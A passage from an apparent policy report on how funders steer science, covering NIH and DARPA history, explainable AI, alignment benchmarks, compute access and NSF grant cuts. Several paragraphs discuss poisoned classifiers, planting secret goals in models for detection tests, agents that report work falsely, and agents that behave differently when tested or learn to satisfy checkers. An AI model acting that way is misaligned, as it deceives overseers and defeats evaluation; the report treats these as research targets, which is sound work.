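When Furman and colleagues instead used research on adult and animal stem cells as the comparison, the American shortfall was clear only in 2002 and 2003. They think this is because laboratories that gave up on human embryos turned to these other cells, which the government would still fund. This makes adult and animal cells a poor comparison, but it also suggests that some researchers moved to the nearest subject with funding, much as Myers's estimates of switching costs would predict.

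The policy therefore kept federal money from paying for research on new stem cell lines, as Bush wanted, until President Obama reversed the restriction in 2009. It did much less to stop the research itself. For several years, it shifted the work toward scientists with wealthy donors or foreign partners. Withholding federal money would probably have had more effect in a field with less private funding, since private donors gave about as much to this research as the government did.

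### Extra money that arrived by luck

Governments usually give more money to a subject when it looks promising, so a rise in discoveries after a budget increase may be poor evidence of the money's effect. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) used a quirk in NIH's rules to avoid this problem in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*.

NIH's review panels are organized by type of science, while the institutes that pay for research are mostly organized by disease. A panel on cell signaling, for example, ranks cancer applications alongside diabetes applications. NCI then funds cancer applications from all the panels in order of their rank within each panel, so an application ranked fifth in a strong group gets the same priority as one ranked fifth in a weak group. Luck therefore largely determines which applications near the funding line win.

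Azoulay and colleagues treated the applications closest to the line as if each had an even chance. They illustrate this with two areas of cancer research that each have five applications near the line, at $2 million apiece:

| Invented example | Cell signaling | Tumor physiology |
|---|---|---|
| Expected funding, at even odds | $5 million | $5 million |
| Applications actually funded | 2 | 3 |
| Actual funding | $4 million | $6 million |
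| Windfall | −$1 million | +$1 million |

Azoulay and colleagues calculated funding windfalls, the extra money an area receives without being more promising, for 14,085 combinations of disease, science and year between 1980 and 2005. They used the 25 applications on either side of each funding line. For example, tumor physiology ends up with $2 million more than cell signaling, though neither area was more promising. The windfalls look random, since an area that was lucky one year was no more likely to have received extra money the year before or the year after.

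Azoulay and colleagues then looked for results in the patents of drug and biotechnology companies. Most of these patents cite scientific papers, and the papers list the grants that supported them, so researchers can trace a grant to a patent in any field, however many years later. They also counted patents that cite similar papers with no NIH funding, because public money might replace research that companies would have paid for themselves. In that case, more patents would cite NIH-funded papers, but the total number of patents would stay the same.

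An extra $10 million for an area raised the total number of company patents by about 2.7, or roughly one for every two or three grants. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about zero to 5.3. A simpler comparison that didn't rely on luck gave a more precise estimate of 3.2, but it could partly reflect money going to areas that were already promising. Both methods found an increase, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the money produced additional patents, but less safe to say how many.

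Few of the patents were for drugs that reached patients. An extra $10 million produced about 0.08 patents on drugs that were approved or in late-stage trials, or about one patent for every $130 million.

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that at least half of the effect on patents fell outside the disease the institute was paying to study. The same $10 million led to about 1.4 additional patents mainly connected with that disease and about 2.2 mainly connected with other diseases. These figures come from separate estimates and add up to more than 2.7, so they aren't exact shares, and the difference between them could be due to chance. The paper gives the example of a study of cell division in frog embryos, which NCI might fund because of cancer but which could also help people who work on aging or on regrowing damaged tissue.

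Azoulay and colleagues assigned each patent a main disease according to which institute had funded most of the papers it cites, which is an imperfect measure of who benefits. A cancer drug that relied mostly on basic research funded by another institute would be counted under the wrong disease. Even if this exaggerates how often funding for one disease leads to patents on another, an institute that looked only for patents on its own disease would miss much of what its funding achieved.

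The study provides less evidence on how to change what scientists work on. Azoulay and colleagues left out grants from targeted calls, which special panels review. The windfalls also came after researchers had written their proposals, so they could not have attracted anyone to the subject beforehand. The study shows the effect of giving an area more money for questions its researchers had already chosen.

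### Topics and discoveries

A disease institute can be fairly confident that a grant for cancer research will pay for cancer research, at least for a few years, but much less confident that the most useful result will concern cancer. Asking for more applied projects may not help much. *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017) reports that Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat found no significant difference in how often "basic" and "applied" NIH grants contributed to company patents.

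Funders may not recognize the discovery they asked for. By 1978, NCI had spent 14 years and billions of dollars looking for a human cancer virus and a vaccine against it. That year its new director gathered a group of eminent scientists to review cancer research. Baruch Blumberg, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering the hepatitis B virus, argued for a vaccine because the virus seemed to cause liver cancer. David Baltimore, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on tumor viruses, wanted to understand the mechanism first. As Scheffler tells it, Baltimore ended the argument by saying that even preventing every case of liver cancer in East Africa would not fulfill their mandate to deal with cancer at home. Some of NCI's advisers did not count the hepatitis B vaccine as the one the institute was looking for, but it became one of the most effective ways to prevent cancer anywhere.

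The same uncertainty applies to a call for research on supervising AI agents. The funder can require every project to study supervision, and if it pays enough, some researchers will move to the subject, but it can't require them to find a method that works. They might find that people reliably miss the most dangerous errors, which would be worth knowing even though no company could sell it. Or the most valuable product might be a large, carefully labeled collection of agents' mistakes, which other researchers then use to study something outside the call. NCI's cell lines were useful in much the same way. A funder can ask for such a collection directly, because making one doesn't depend on any particular theory being right.

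## What directed programs in computing changed

In the 1980s DARPA paid for a collection of thousands of recorded sentences with accurate transcripts, which researchers could use to test speech recognition programs. The collection changed speech research more than DARPA's earlier attempt to commission a finished machine.

### A thousand words in five years

DARPA's Speech Understanding Research program ran from 1971 to 1976. A study group led by Allen Newell, a founder of AI research, had proposed the target of building a system within five years that could understand connected speech, without pauses between words, from many speakers using a vocabulary of 1,000 words. The system had to misunderstand fewer than 10 percent of sentences and could use about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. A computer that performed a million instructions a second could therefore spend five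 minutes processing each second of speech. The target was still ambitious, because almost nobody had worked on connected speech before.

DARPA funded several teams, and a Carnegie Mellon University system called Harpy met the target. According to *The Harpy speech recognition system*, Harpy grew out of a comparison of two earlier Carnegie Mellon systems. It represented each sentence it could recognize as a path through a network. As it processed speech, it followed only a few of the most promising paths, which greatly reduced the computation needed.

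People disagreed about what this success proved. The target allowed a narrow task and an artificial grammar, but the study group hadn't set a numerical limit on how restrictive the grammar could be. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, a grammar that allows only 30 words at each point in a sentence permits about 729 million six-word sentences. If any of the 1,000 words could come next, there would be a billion billion. Recognizing speech is far easier with the restricted grammar, but the system fails when someone phrases a request in an unexpected way. Teams outside Carnegie Mellon had chosen other tasks with looser grammars, so their worse scores didn't show that their methods were worse.

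DARPA did not fund a second program, and the US government paid for almost no speech recognition research for about a decade. The researchers had met the target without producing anything a government agency wanted to use.

Later speech recognizers kept Harpy's method of following a few good paths, but they also relied on probabilities, which Harpy did not use. One of Harpy's two predecessors had used them, and IBM developed the statistical approach further with its own money. A funder that judged only by the 1976 results would have backed Harpy over the statistical approach.

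### One score for every team

Charles Wayne, a DARPA program manager, restarted the funding in the mid-1980s by building the new program around evaluation. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) argues that no other kind of program could have won funding in the United States at the time. Officials remembered impressive demonstrations that had led nowhere. According to a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), the evaluations began as "an attempt to ensure against fraud."

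DARPA gave every team the same recordings and transcripts for building its system. The teams then ran their systems on recordings they had not seen before, and a neutral government laboratory, the National Bureau of Standards, handled the scoring. Pallett, in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, set out the procedures for one of the first rounds, which used both recorded speech and "live talkers." The usual score was the word error rate:

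word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

A computer can calculate a system's test score in seconds. Some researchers resented being told exactly what to do and then tested twice a year, but they were soon testing their own systems every hour. *More than Marketing?* (2024) calls this "hill climbing," in which a team makes a small change, checks the score, and keeps the change if the score improves.

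The shared data also attracted teams that DARPA did not pay. Newcomers no longer had to record and transcribe hours of speech before starting, so even researchers who never applied for a grant could switch to speech research more easily. Many groups joined the evaluations without funding to compare results and learn from the other teams.

DARPA used the same approach for written language. In its early tests of information extraction, systems had to fill in a form with details from a naval message, such as a ship's location and activity. At first, each team had to build the whole system. In 1995 the organizers split the work into tasks so that smaller teams could take part, according to a seminar abstract from ISI, a research institute at the University of Southern California. One task, finding the names of people, places and organizations in a text, became a standard research problem. Researchers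 were still using data from a successor program almost 20 years after its release.

*Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (Anderson, Jurafsky and McFarland, 2012) provides the best measurement of the effect on the wider field. Anderson and his colleagues sorted computational linguistics papers from 1980 to 2008 by topic and tracked authors as they moved between topics. They found that the government evaluations of 1989 to 1994 brought new researchers into the field and linked its early topics to later statistical methods. Authors also became more likely to keep publishing in the field during those years.

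DARPA probably sped up AI's move from hand-written rules to machine learning, which had already begun. IBM was already using statistical methods and also helped develop the idea of a common task. Computers were getting faster, and more text was available in digital form. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives DARPA much of the credit because it had the authority and money to make shared tests the norm, but it is unclear how much would have changed without DARPA. DARPA more clearly influenced which problems researchers used the new methods to solve. Many American researchers worked on translation into English, which the government wanted for reading foreign material, while Microsoft needed translation out of English to sell its products abroad.

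### What the score left out

Suppose a programmer tells an AI agent, "Do not delete the tests." One speech recognizer transcribes this as "Do now delete the tests," and another as "Do not delete tests." Each makes one mistake in five words, a word error rate of 20 percent, but only the first mistake would lead the agent to delete the tests.

The early test data also made some research hard to pursue. DARPA's first large collection did not support work on different accents, microphones or speaking styles, though researchers were already studying these problems. A committee later designed new tests that covered them. Even so, by one estimate, speech recognizers made two to four times as many errors in real use as in the evaluations.

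For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers about how natural language processing had changed. Senior researchers remembered an earlier period of "patient money," when DARPA asked for no deliverables and a demonstration succeeded if it amazed people. One said that under Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, the agency wanted metrics every year. Some regretted that ideas that didn't score well immediately had lost funding, and blamed this for the neglect of neural networks until 2011. Others thought this testing had brought people together and made them abandon elegant methods that didn't work.

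Interviews with 26 people can't show which effect was larger, and faster computers and larger datasets also contributed to the return of neural networks. But if the critics are even partly right, yearly scoring delayed the technique behind today's AI models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviews a similar criticism that benchmarks in more recent AI research favor methods that reliably improve with more computing power and crowd out other approaches. Shared tests can therefore get many researchers to work on the same problem while discouraging them from trying different ways to solve it.

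### A billion dollars for machine intelligence

In 1983, before the shared speech tests began, DARPA started a much larger program called Strategic Computing, meant to produce machines that could see, hear, speak and reason. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, put the spending at just over $1 billion by 1993. DARPA commissioned their history but later withdrew its support, and they never got full access to the agency's files.

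The program's founders disagreed about how to direct it. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, imagined a pyramid of technologies. Better chips and shared facilities would make new kinds of computers possible, those computers would run more powerful AI software, and that software would lead to machine intelligence. Kahn wanted to see where the research led before choosing applications. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought Congress would pay only for specific machines with a timetable. The final plan included both Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's timetable.

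Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* describes the three planned applications: robotic vehicles for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle management software for the Navy. Roland and Shiman's account of the results is mixed:

| Goal | Result |
|---|---|
| Robotic land vehicle | Canceled, though work continued on a related research vehicle |
| Pilot's associate | Canceled after producing some useful components |
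| Naval battle management | Two planning and analysis systems that the Navy used |
| Speech and language | Met or exceeded the goals set in 1983 |
| Computer vision | Fell well short |
| General-purpose expert system | Never achieved |
| Computers with many processors | Worked, but were very hard to program |

An expert system applies rules taken from human specialists, such as an experienced supply officer's rules for loading ships. Researchers could build a good one for a single job, but they couldn't build a general version that worked for the vehicle, the pilot and the Navy. The vehicle also needed software to interpret its camera images, but nobody wrote any that did so consistently.

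Roland and Shiman conclude that the program failed because its parts never connected. They contrast it with the Apollo spacecraft, whose engineers already had most of the components or could soon develop them, while DARPA was trying to coordinate components that nobody had invented yet. If a machine depends on four inventions and each has a 70 percent chance of arriving in time, the chance of getting all four is 24 percent.

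Poor management might also explain the failure. DARPA tried at least eight ways of managing the program. Kahn, Cooper and another of its leaders left within months of each other in 1985, and the program then lost funding in two years of budget cuts. But speech research went through the same upheaval and met its goals. This suggests that management was not the only cause, although speech researchers also had shared data and a clear score, and their task may have been easier.

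The money still bought some useful things. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that one logistics program contributed enough to the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. DARPA also supported a service that manufactured chips for university researchers, who could not otherwise have tested their designs. The service had started before Strategic Computing and never became a business, so it played much the same role as the National Cancer Institute's cell lines.

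DARPA gradually moved Strategic Computing's money to faster computers for scientific problems, and the program ended almost unnoticed in 1993. Congress never asked what had become of machine intelligence. Companies now sell AI models that can see, hear, speak and reason, but these rely on neural networks rather than expert systems, the main approach in the 1983 plan.

### Explanations for analysts and operators

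The closest precedent for directed alignment research is DARPA's Explainable AI program, which ran from 2017 to 2021. DARPA wanted AI systems that could explain their decisions well enough for people to know when to trust them. For example, an intelligence analyst whose software flags a video as suspicious needs to know why the video was flagged and whether to believe the software.

The program manager, David Gunning, included the psychology of explanation in the program from the start. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), his August 2016 briefing for potential applicants, covered models that are easier to explain, ways of presenting the explanations, and what makes an explanation work for a person.

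Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), describe 11 teams that built explainable systems and a twelfth that studied the psychology. The 11 teams worked on software that helps analysts sort through images and video, on autonomous machines such as drones, or on both. They took three main approaches:

- **Deep explanation:** change a neural network so that it learns features people can understand, or train a second network to describe what the first is doing.
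- **Interpretable models:** use a method whose reasoning is easier to follow, such as a list of rules.
- **Model induction:** treat the system as a black box, vary its inputs, and build a simpler model that predicts its behavior.

DARPA had no metric for explanations equivalent to the word error rate. Gunning and Aha argue that an explanation must be judged by how much it helps people, which requires experiments with human subjects. The teams planned to compare people who received full, partial or no explanations, and to include others who used an ordinary AI system. They would measure whether people were satisfied, understood the system, did their task better, and trusted the system when they should. The Naval Research Laboratory acted as an independent evaluator.

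*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation by DARPA official Turek, reports that about 12,700 people took part in the user studies, 1,900 of them under a researcher's supervision. People preferred systems that gave explanations, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong. They could also make people perform worse, because interpreting them took mental effort.

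These findings matter for research on supervising AI agents. The explanations helped most when the agent had made a mistake, which is when a supervisor most needs help. But people like explanations even when these don't improve their work, so a company that judges explanations by customer satisfaction could easily adopt a useless one. Turek's presentation lists these as general lessons without effect sizes, so they are more useful for designing experiments than for deciding how to supervise an agent.

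No team found a kind of explanation that worked everywhere. One of the 11 teams, at Oregon State University, compared four combinations of explanations and found that none was clearly best. The team got better results by giving people a structured way to review the AI's decisions, adapted from the military's after-action reviews. People who used it found more of the flaws in the AI's reasoning and raised fewer false alarms. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, which draws lessons from the program, reports that explanations had to be closely tailored to each situation. Many AI agents that seemed to perform well were also so brittle that there was little sensible reasoning to explain.

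Some of the methods were also useful for other purposes. A Berkeley technique checked whether an image classifier relied on the same kind of evidence it had used in training. Turek reports that the technique raised the classifier's accuracy at identifying birds from 82.3 to 85.0 percent. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon built a tool to find "poisoned" classifiers, which someone has secretly trained to make a mistake when a certain pattern appears. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors alone.

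### Where interpretability research came from

DARPA's program gave more money to existing research on how neural networks work and connected it to psychology. Gunning and Aha explain that the program's three approaches built on promising research that predated DARPA's planning, including ways to visualize the layers of an image network.

Much of today's alignment research on neural networks also has a different aim from that of DARPA's teams. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the parts of a network and work out how they combine to produce its behavior. Someone who wants to know whether a model is planning to deceive its user needs an accurate account of what the model is computing, even if no ordinary user could follow it. DARPA's teams wanted to help analysts and operators make decisions, so an incomplete account could be good enough if it improved those decisions.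 Companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did much of the early work on mechanistic interpretability, and nonprofits and universities have also contributed.

The two subjects overlap. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, ACM's outline of a talk on the program, includes Network Dissection, a method for matching individual units in an image network to concepts such as lamps or trees. Its inventors at MIT published it in 2017, the year the program began, so the program can't have paid for the original idea. It could have funded later versions, or the training of students who went on to interpretability research elsewhere.

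These dates and the difference in aims suggest that DARPA contributed more to research on how people use explanations than to mechanistic interpretability. An evaluator could test this more firmly by listing the papers that acknowledge the program, counting how many interpretability papers from companies and nonprofits cite them, and checking how many of those papers' authors had worked on one of the 12 teams. Counting papers that use the words "explainable AI" would be a much weaker test, because researchers can relabel existing work.

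Testing explanations with people, as the program required, did not become standard practice. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that researchers often describe methods as explainable without testing them on the people who are supposed to understand them. Cost is probably one reason. A speech team could rerun its test every hour for almost nothing, but a team working on explanations had to recruit new people each time it changed its method.

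### Which alignment questions could use a shared test

Speech researchers had a score that anyone could calculate, and enough of them already knew how to build a recognizer. They also had nearly continuous government funding for about three decades, and the government wanted to use the results. The score helped keep the money coming, because officials could show their superiors a chart of falling error rates. Few alignment questions have all four advantages:

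| Question | How to score an answer | Who could start now | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an AI agent report its work truthfully? | Compare its reports with a log, automatically | Software testers, AI researchers | Companies that deploy agents |
| When do supervisors miss an agent's mistakes? | Plant mistakes and test people | Psychologists, interface designers | Employers, regulators |
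| Will a robot stay within a speed limit? | Check a proof by computer, then test the robot | Control engineers | Robot makers |
| Does a model have a hidden goal? | No agreed method for ordinary models | A small group of specialists | AI developers, governments |

Truthful reporting by agents is the problem most like speech recognition. A funder could publish a set of programming jobs and keep others secret for testing. A researcher would need about 550 jobs for each version of an agent to tell reliably whether a new version has cut the rate of false reports from 8 percent to 4 percent. A computer could run and score these overnight. The score should also give more weight to serious false reports, such as claiming to have run the safety tests, than to minor ones, such as claiming to have corrected a spelling mistake. This would avoid the main flaw of the word error rate, which counts all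 errors equally.

Unlike a speech recognizer, an AI agent might behave differently because someone is testing it. An agent that recognizes the test could report truthfully there and not elsewhere. A developer who trains an agent to score well might also teach it to write reports that satisfy the checker. Keeping some jobs secret prevents an agent from memorizing the answers but solves neither problem. The funder would have to keep changing the jobs, make them look like ordinary work, and compare the scores with what agents do for real customers.

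Research on supervision has a clear enough measure, the share of mistakes that people catch, but repeating the measurement is expensive. If each of the 1,100 jobs in the comparison needed a programmer to supervise it for one hour at $75 an hour, one comparison would cost about $83,000, too much for anyone to run it every hour. A funder could reduce the cost by paying for a shared collection of recorded agent sessions with every mistake marked. Psychologists could then start work without building an agent, much as DARPA's recordings let newcomers start work on speech recognition. They would still need to pay people to watch the sessions, so progress would be slower than in speech recognition, and four years might not be enough.

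Safety questions vary the most in how much they depend on new inventions. Control engineers already know how to specify a speed limit for a robot and prove that the robot will stay within it, so a funder can set a target and expect proposals that meet it, as NSF did in 2023. ARIA's plan for a gatekeeper is more like Strategic Computing because it depends on several inventions together, and one of them, an accurate model of the world, may never be built.

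Methods for finding hidden goals are hard to test on an ordinary model because nobody knows which hidden goals, if any, it has. Researchers can instead train a model to have a secret goal and ask other teams to find it. The search for poisoned classifiers in DARPA's Explainable AI program worked in much the same way, because someone had planted the flaw and knew where it was. Such a test would give the field a way to score methods, and teams without grants could take part. However, a planted goal may be easier to find than one that developed by accident during training, so a method could do well on the test and still miss accidental goals.

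A funder that adopts any of these tests should keep some of its money for research that doesn't use them. A theorist who thinks hidden goals are the wrong way to describe what happens inside a model would score zero on a test of finding them, but could still be right. Under DARPA's yearly speech and language tests, researchers with an unpopular method had to show good results almost immediately. A program could reserve a fifth of its budget for researchers like these and judge them after five years. By then it would also know whether its test scores were related to how AI systems behave in use.

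## What grants cannot supply in AI safety research

Even if a funder chooses a good question, writes a clear call and finds the right reviewers, the researchers it funds might still lack the money, the models or the time to answer the question. These shortages are worse in alignment than in most sciences, because a few companies own the AI systems that most need study and replace them every few months.

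### How much money there is

There is no reliable total for spending on alignment-relevant research. The figures that funders publish cover different periods and often mix public and private money:

| Program | Amount | What the amount counts |
|---|---|---|
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million | Two rounds of grants from 2023, including foundation money |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | One multiyear program built around one approach |
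| The Alignment Project | Over £27 million | Money from governments, companies, investors and charities |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical AI safety research | About $40 million | Grants it planned to make over five months |

The three government-led programs total about $134 million at $1.33 to the pound, or $34 million a year if they spend it over four years. Open Philanthropy planned to give away more than that yearly amount in five months. The comparison probably understates government funding, because it leaves out safety projects funded through NSF's open calls, DARPA's contracts, and everything the European Union and China spend. But the government total also includes private money. UK AISI lists 16 backers of the Alignment Project, ten of them companies, investors or charities, but doesn't give their individual contributions, so the public share is unclear.

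AI companies rarely publish what they spend on safety research, and any figure would depend on what they counted. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell, so it could be counted as safety research or product development. A hypothetical company with 100 safety researchers who each cost $1 million a year, including computing, would spend ten times the annual budget of NSF's safety program. But that spending wouldn't show that the company was studying the same questions as the NSF program, which is a weakness in the White House's 2026 warning against crowding fields where private capital is abundant.

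Governments have much more money for AI than they give to alignment. The Alignment Project fund is less than 1 percent of the $5 billion the United States has promised for AI in science. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that this money will come from the budgets of NSF, NASA and other agencies. NSF spent about $1 billion on computing research in 2024, according to *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026), so the $10 million a year for its safety program would have been about 1 percent of that.

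A modest increase in funding could therefore make a large difference. The Alignment Project funded 60 applicants and turned down another 41 it had shortlisted. If it splits its £27 million evenly, each winner gets £450,000. Funding the other 41 at the same rate would have cost about £18 million, roughly the price of a few miles of road. Some of those proposals presumably deserved to lose, but a government that wanted more of this research could have funded others.

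### Access to models and computing power

Researchers outside an AI company usually use its best models the way customers do, by sending prompts and receiving answers. Sometimes they can also train a model further on their own examples. This access lets them measure how often an AI agent gives false reports about its work, but it rarely lets them find out why, because the company keeps private both its training records and the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. The company can also retire the model halfway through a grant, which prevents anyone else from repeating the experiment.

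Open-weight models, which anyone can download, remove several of these obstacles. A researcher can look inside the model as it works, change parts of it, train it to have a secret goal, and keep the exact version for later teams to check. But a researcher can't tell from the weights alone which training examples caused a behavior. That also requires the training data, which the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, releases with its OLMo models. The institute leads the project on open models for science that NSF and NVIDIA are funding. The project may be one of NSF's more useful contributions to alignment research, though the agency funded it for other reasons.

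Large open-weight models are also expensive to run. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, which would fill 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A team might rent 32 chips to leave some working space. At a hypothetical price of $3 per chip per hour, a month of continuous use would cost about $69,000. NSF discourages computing projects from spending more than $300,000 in a year, and this team would spend that much on chip rental alone in a little over four months.

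The Alignment Project's cloud credits help with this cost. Amazon offered up to £5 million, or about £83,000 for each of the 60 projects if split equally, which would run the 32 chips for about seven weeks. AISI could give the teams that train models more by giving the economists none. Governments also provide computing directly. In 2024 the United States began piloting a National AI Research Resource, which gives academics free time on public and company machines. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 chips, enough for about 170 experiments of this size at once, but alignment researchers share it with other users.

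Free computing removes a cost, but it doesn't give researchers permission to study behaviors that appear only in a company's unreleased model. Training a comparable model from scratch can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, many times the Alignment Project's budget.

However, a government can negotiate for access that a university can't buy. AISI staff have tested models before their release under voluntary agreements with companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also back the Alignment Project, so AISI is well placed to ask them to host a few grantees. A company that backs the fund doesn't have to open its models, though, and one that grants access can withdraw it from a researcher who finds something embarrassing. AISI could reduce this risk by agreeing with the company on the right to publish before the research starts.

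Researchers can study many alignment questions without access to closed models. A mathematician can prove a result about a warehouse robot without a chatbot, and a psychologist can study supervisors using recordings of an open-weight agent at work. A team looking for hidden goals can plant them in several open models of different sizes. If its method works on all of them, a company has good reason to try it on a closed model. But a behavior may appear only in models more capable than any that outsiders can download, and tests on smaller models can't rule that out.

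### Ten doublings

NSF posted its call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems on February 27, 2023, with a first deadline of May 26. By December 12, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) had announced two awards to faculty at the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory. The first round therefore took at most nine and a half months from call to award.

Researchers may now wait longer for grants. One university told the Association of American Universities that its winning NSF proposals took an average of 395 days, or about 16 months when 90 days for writing are included (Agarwal, 2026, *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery*). That university may not be typical, but AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) found that the time from application to award had grown at NIH too.

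AI changes a great deal in 16 months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, counted in hours of a skilled person's work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. After *m* months it will have grown by a factor of

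2^(*m*/3.6)

if the trend holds. A three-year grant spans ten doublings, or growth of about a thousandfold. The wait before the grant adds more:

| Milestone | Months after the call | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Award, at the 2023 pace | 9.5 | 6-fold |
| Award, after a 395-day wait | 16 | 22-fold |
| First paper, a year after the slower award | 28 | 220-fold |

The thousandfold figure is not a forecast. METR found that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. A thousand times that is about 14 years of full-time work, far beyond anything METR could test. If the doubling time lengthened to seven months, growth over three years would be 35-fold. An agent that completes a task half the time is also far from reliable. But even 35-fold growth would take an agent from tasks that last an hour to tasks that last most of a working week.

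Some findings from the psychologist's study of supervisors would outlast such a change. Suppose the study finds that programmers miss 30 percent of a particular agent's harmful edits. That number will be obsolete before it is published, because a new agent that makes different mistakes will have replaced the one studied. A finding that people stop checking carefully after 40 minutes without an error is likely to last, because human attention changes much more slowly than agents do. Even this could become less relevant if agents work for days and nobody tries to watch them live. The psychologist might do better to study how people check a finished week of work.

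Other research results also differ in how long they stay useful. A list of prompts that trick one chatbot will be useless in a year, while a sound method for estimating how often any chatbot can be tricked should still work. Precise definitions, such as what it means for an agent to report its work truthfully, also stay useful for a long time. Theorems remain valid permanently, but a funder may no longer need three years to get one. AI systems have already proved famous mathematical results, so a theorist with a well-stated conjecture about agents could have an answer within weeks, and working out which conjecture is worth proving would take longer than proving it.

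Funders can also move faster. NSF said in August 2026 that it planned rapid short-term grants alongside long-term awards, and its officers can already approve exploratory grants without outside review. DARPA's AI Forge limits its first projects to twelve months, though that is still long enough for tenfold growth at METR's rate. Under an ordinary grant, researchers can replace last year's agent with this year's, provided the question stays the same. Agents that write software can also build the experiment, so the same progress that makes results outdated helps researchers produce some of them sooner. But it does little to speed up recruiting 60 programmers or a university's ethics review.

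### Grants that NSF ended or never made

A three-year research project also needs a funder that will keep paying for three years. In spring 2025, NSF began ending grants that no longer matched its priorities. By May 21, its official list of terminated grants included 1,752 awards worth $1.4 billion, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*. Almost half were in the directorate for science education. A federal court in California ordered NSF to reinstate some awards that June, but in September another judge declined to halt the termination of more than 1,600 grants, as Lakhani (2025) reported in *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn in National Science Foundation grants*.

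NSF cut computing grants less than those in education or social science. *NSF Summary*, by Grant Witness, a group that tracks the cuts, lists 85 terminated computing grants worth $44.6 million. That is about 8 percent of the 1,043 terminations it lists, a total lower than NSF's own count. The $44.6 million equals about 4 percent of what NSF spent on computing research in 2024.

None of the canceled AI projects in the main news reports was about alignment. O'Brien, of the Associated Press, described a computer scientist studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information, and others helping people detect AI-generated deepfakes. Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) also listed deepfakes among the main subjects. These projects deal with AI's effects on the public rather than whether an AI agent obeys its operator.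 Anyone could check for canceled safety grants by searching NSF's list for "SLES," the prefix on every title in its safety program.

Safety researchers are more likely to have missed out on grants that NSF never made. Agarwal reports that NSF's computing directorate had made 474 awards in the fiscal year by July 5, 2026, 43 percent fewer than the average of 838 by the same date in fiscal 2021 to 2024. Awards across NSF were down 63 percent.

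Some of these awards were only late. In *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*, Quinn (2026) reports that NSF had made 6,200 awards by mid-September, compared with 8,600 a year earlier and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. The gap with the previous year had narrowed to 28 percent, from 42 percent in early July. But even in 2025, NSF made its fewest awards since 1985, Ross (2026) calculates in *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations*.

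Staff losses are one reason NSF has issued fewer new grants. Cobb reported that in February 2026 NSF had 65 percent of the staff it had a year earlier, mostly because of voluntary resignations, though it intended to start hiring again. Wen (2026) gives two other reasons in *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Nature*. NSF put $1 billion of its budget into a central account, most of it reportedly for a program of "major research challenges" in fields such as advanced materials and AI. It also began paying most new grants in full upfront instead of in yearly installments.

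Paying for each grant in full up front temporarily reduces the number of new grants, even if the budget stays the same. A program with $100 million a year might make 100 four-year grants annually, each worth $1 million and paid in four yearly installments. In the year it switches to paying up front, it still owes $75 million on older grants, so it can afford only 25 new ones. The number rises to 50 the next year, then 75, and returns to 100 in the fourth year. Part of NSF's decline in new grants may therefore be temporary. Prepaid grants are also safer from later budget cuts, although NSF can still terminate them.

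NSF's funding rate fell from 26 percent to 19 percent in fiscal 2025, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). For a grant worth $800,000 to the researcher, this lowers the expected value of applying from $208,000 to $152,000. A specialist in another field who was already hesitant to switch to alignment now has even less reason to do so.

Private money can be unreliable too. OpenAI set up a team in 2023 to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured to date, and dissolved it within a year. Foundations also change their priorities, and they can't fund everyone who loses a government grant. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* reports that researchers who lost NSF grants for work on inclusion found foundations overwhelmed by similar requests. A safety researcher who wants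 to keep a laboratory open for ten years probably needs several kinds of funder.

### How a threat changes proposals

An agency can change what researchers propose by terminating only a few grants. Suppose any grant on an out-of-favor subject has a 10 percent chance of being terminated each year (an invented figure). A four-year project then has about a 66 percent chance of finishing. A professor who could win an equal grant on another subject would choose that subject, especially if a doctoral student's dissertation depended on the money.

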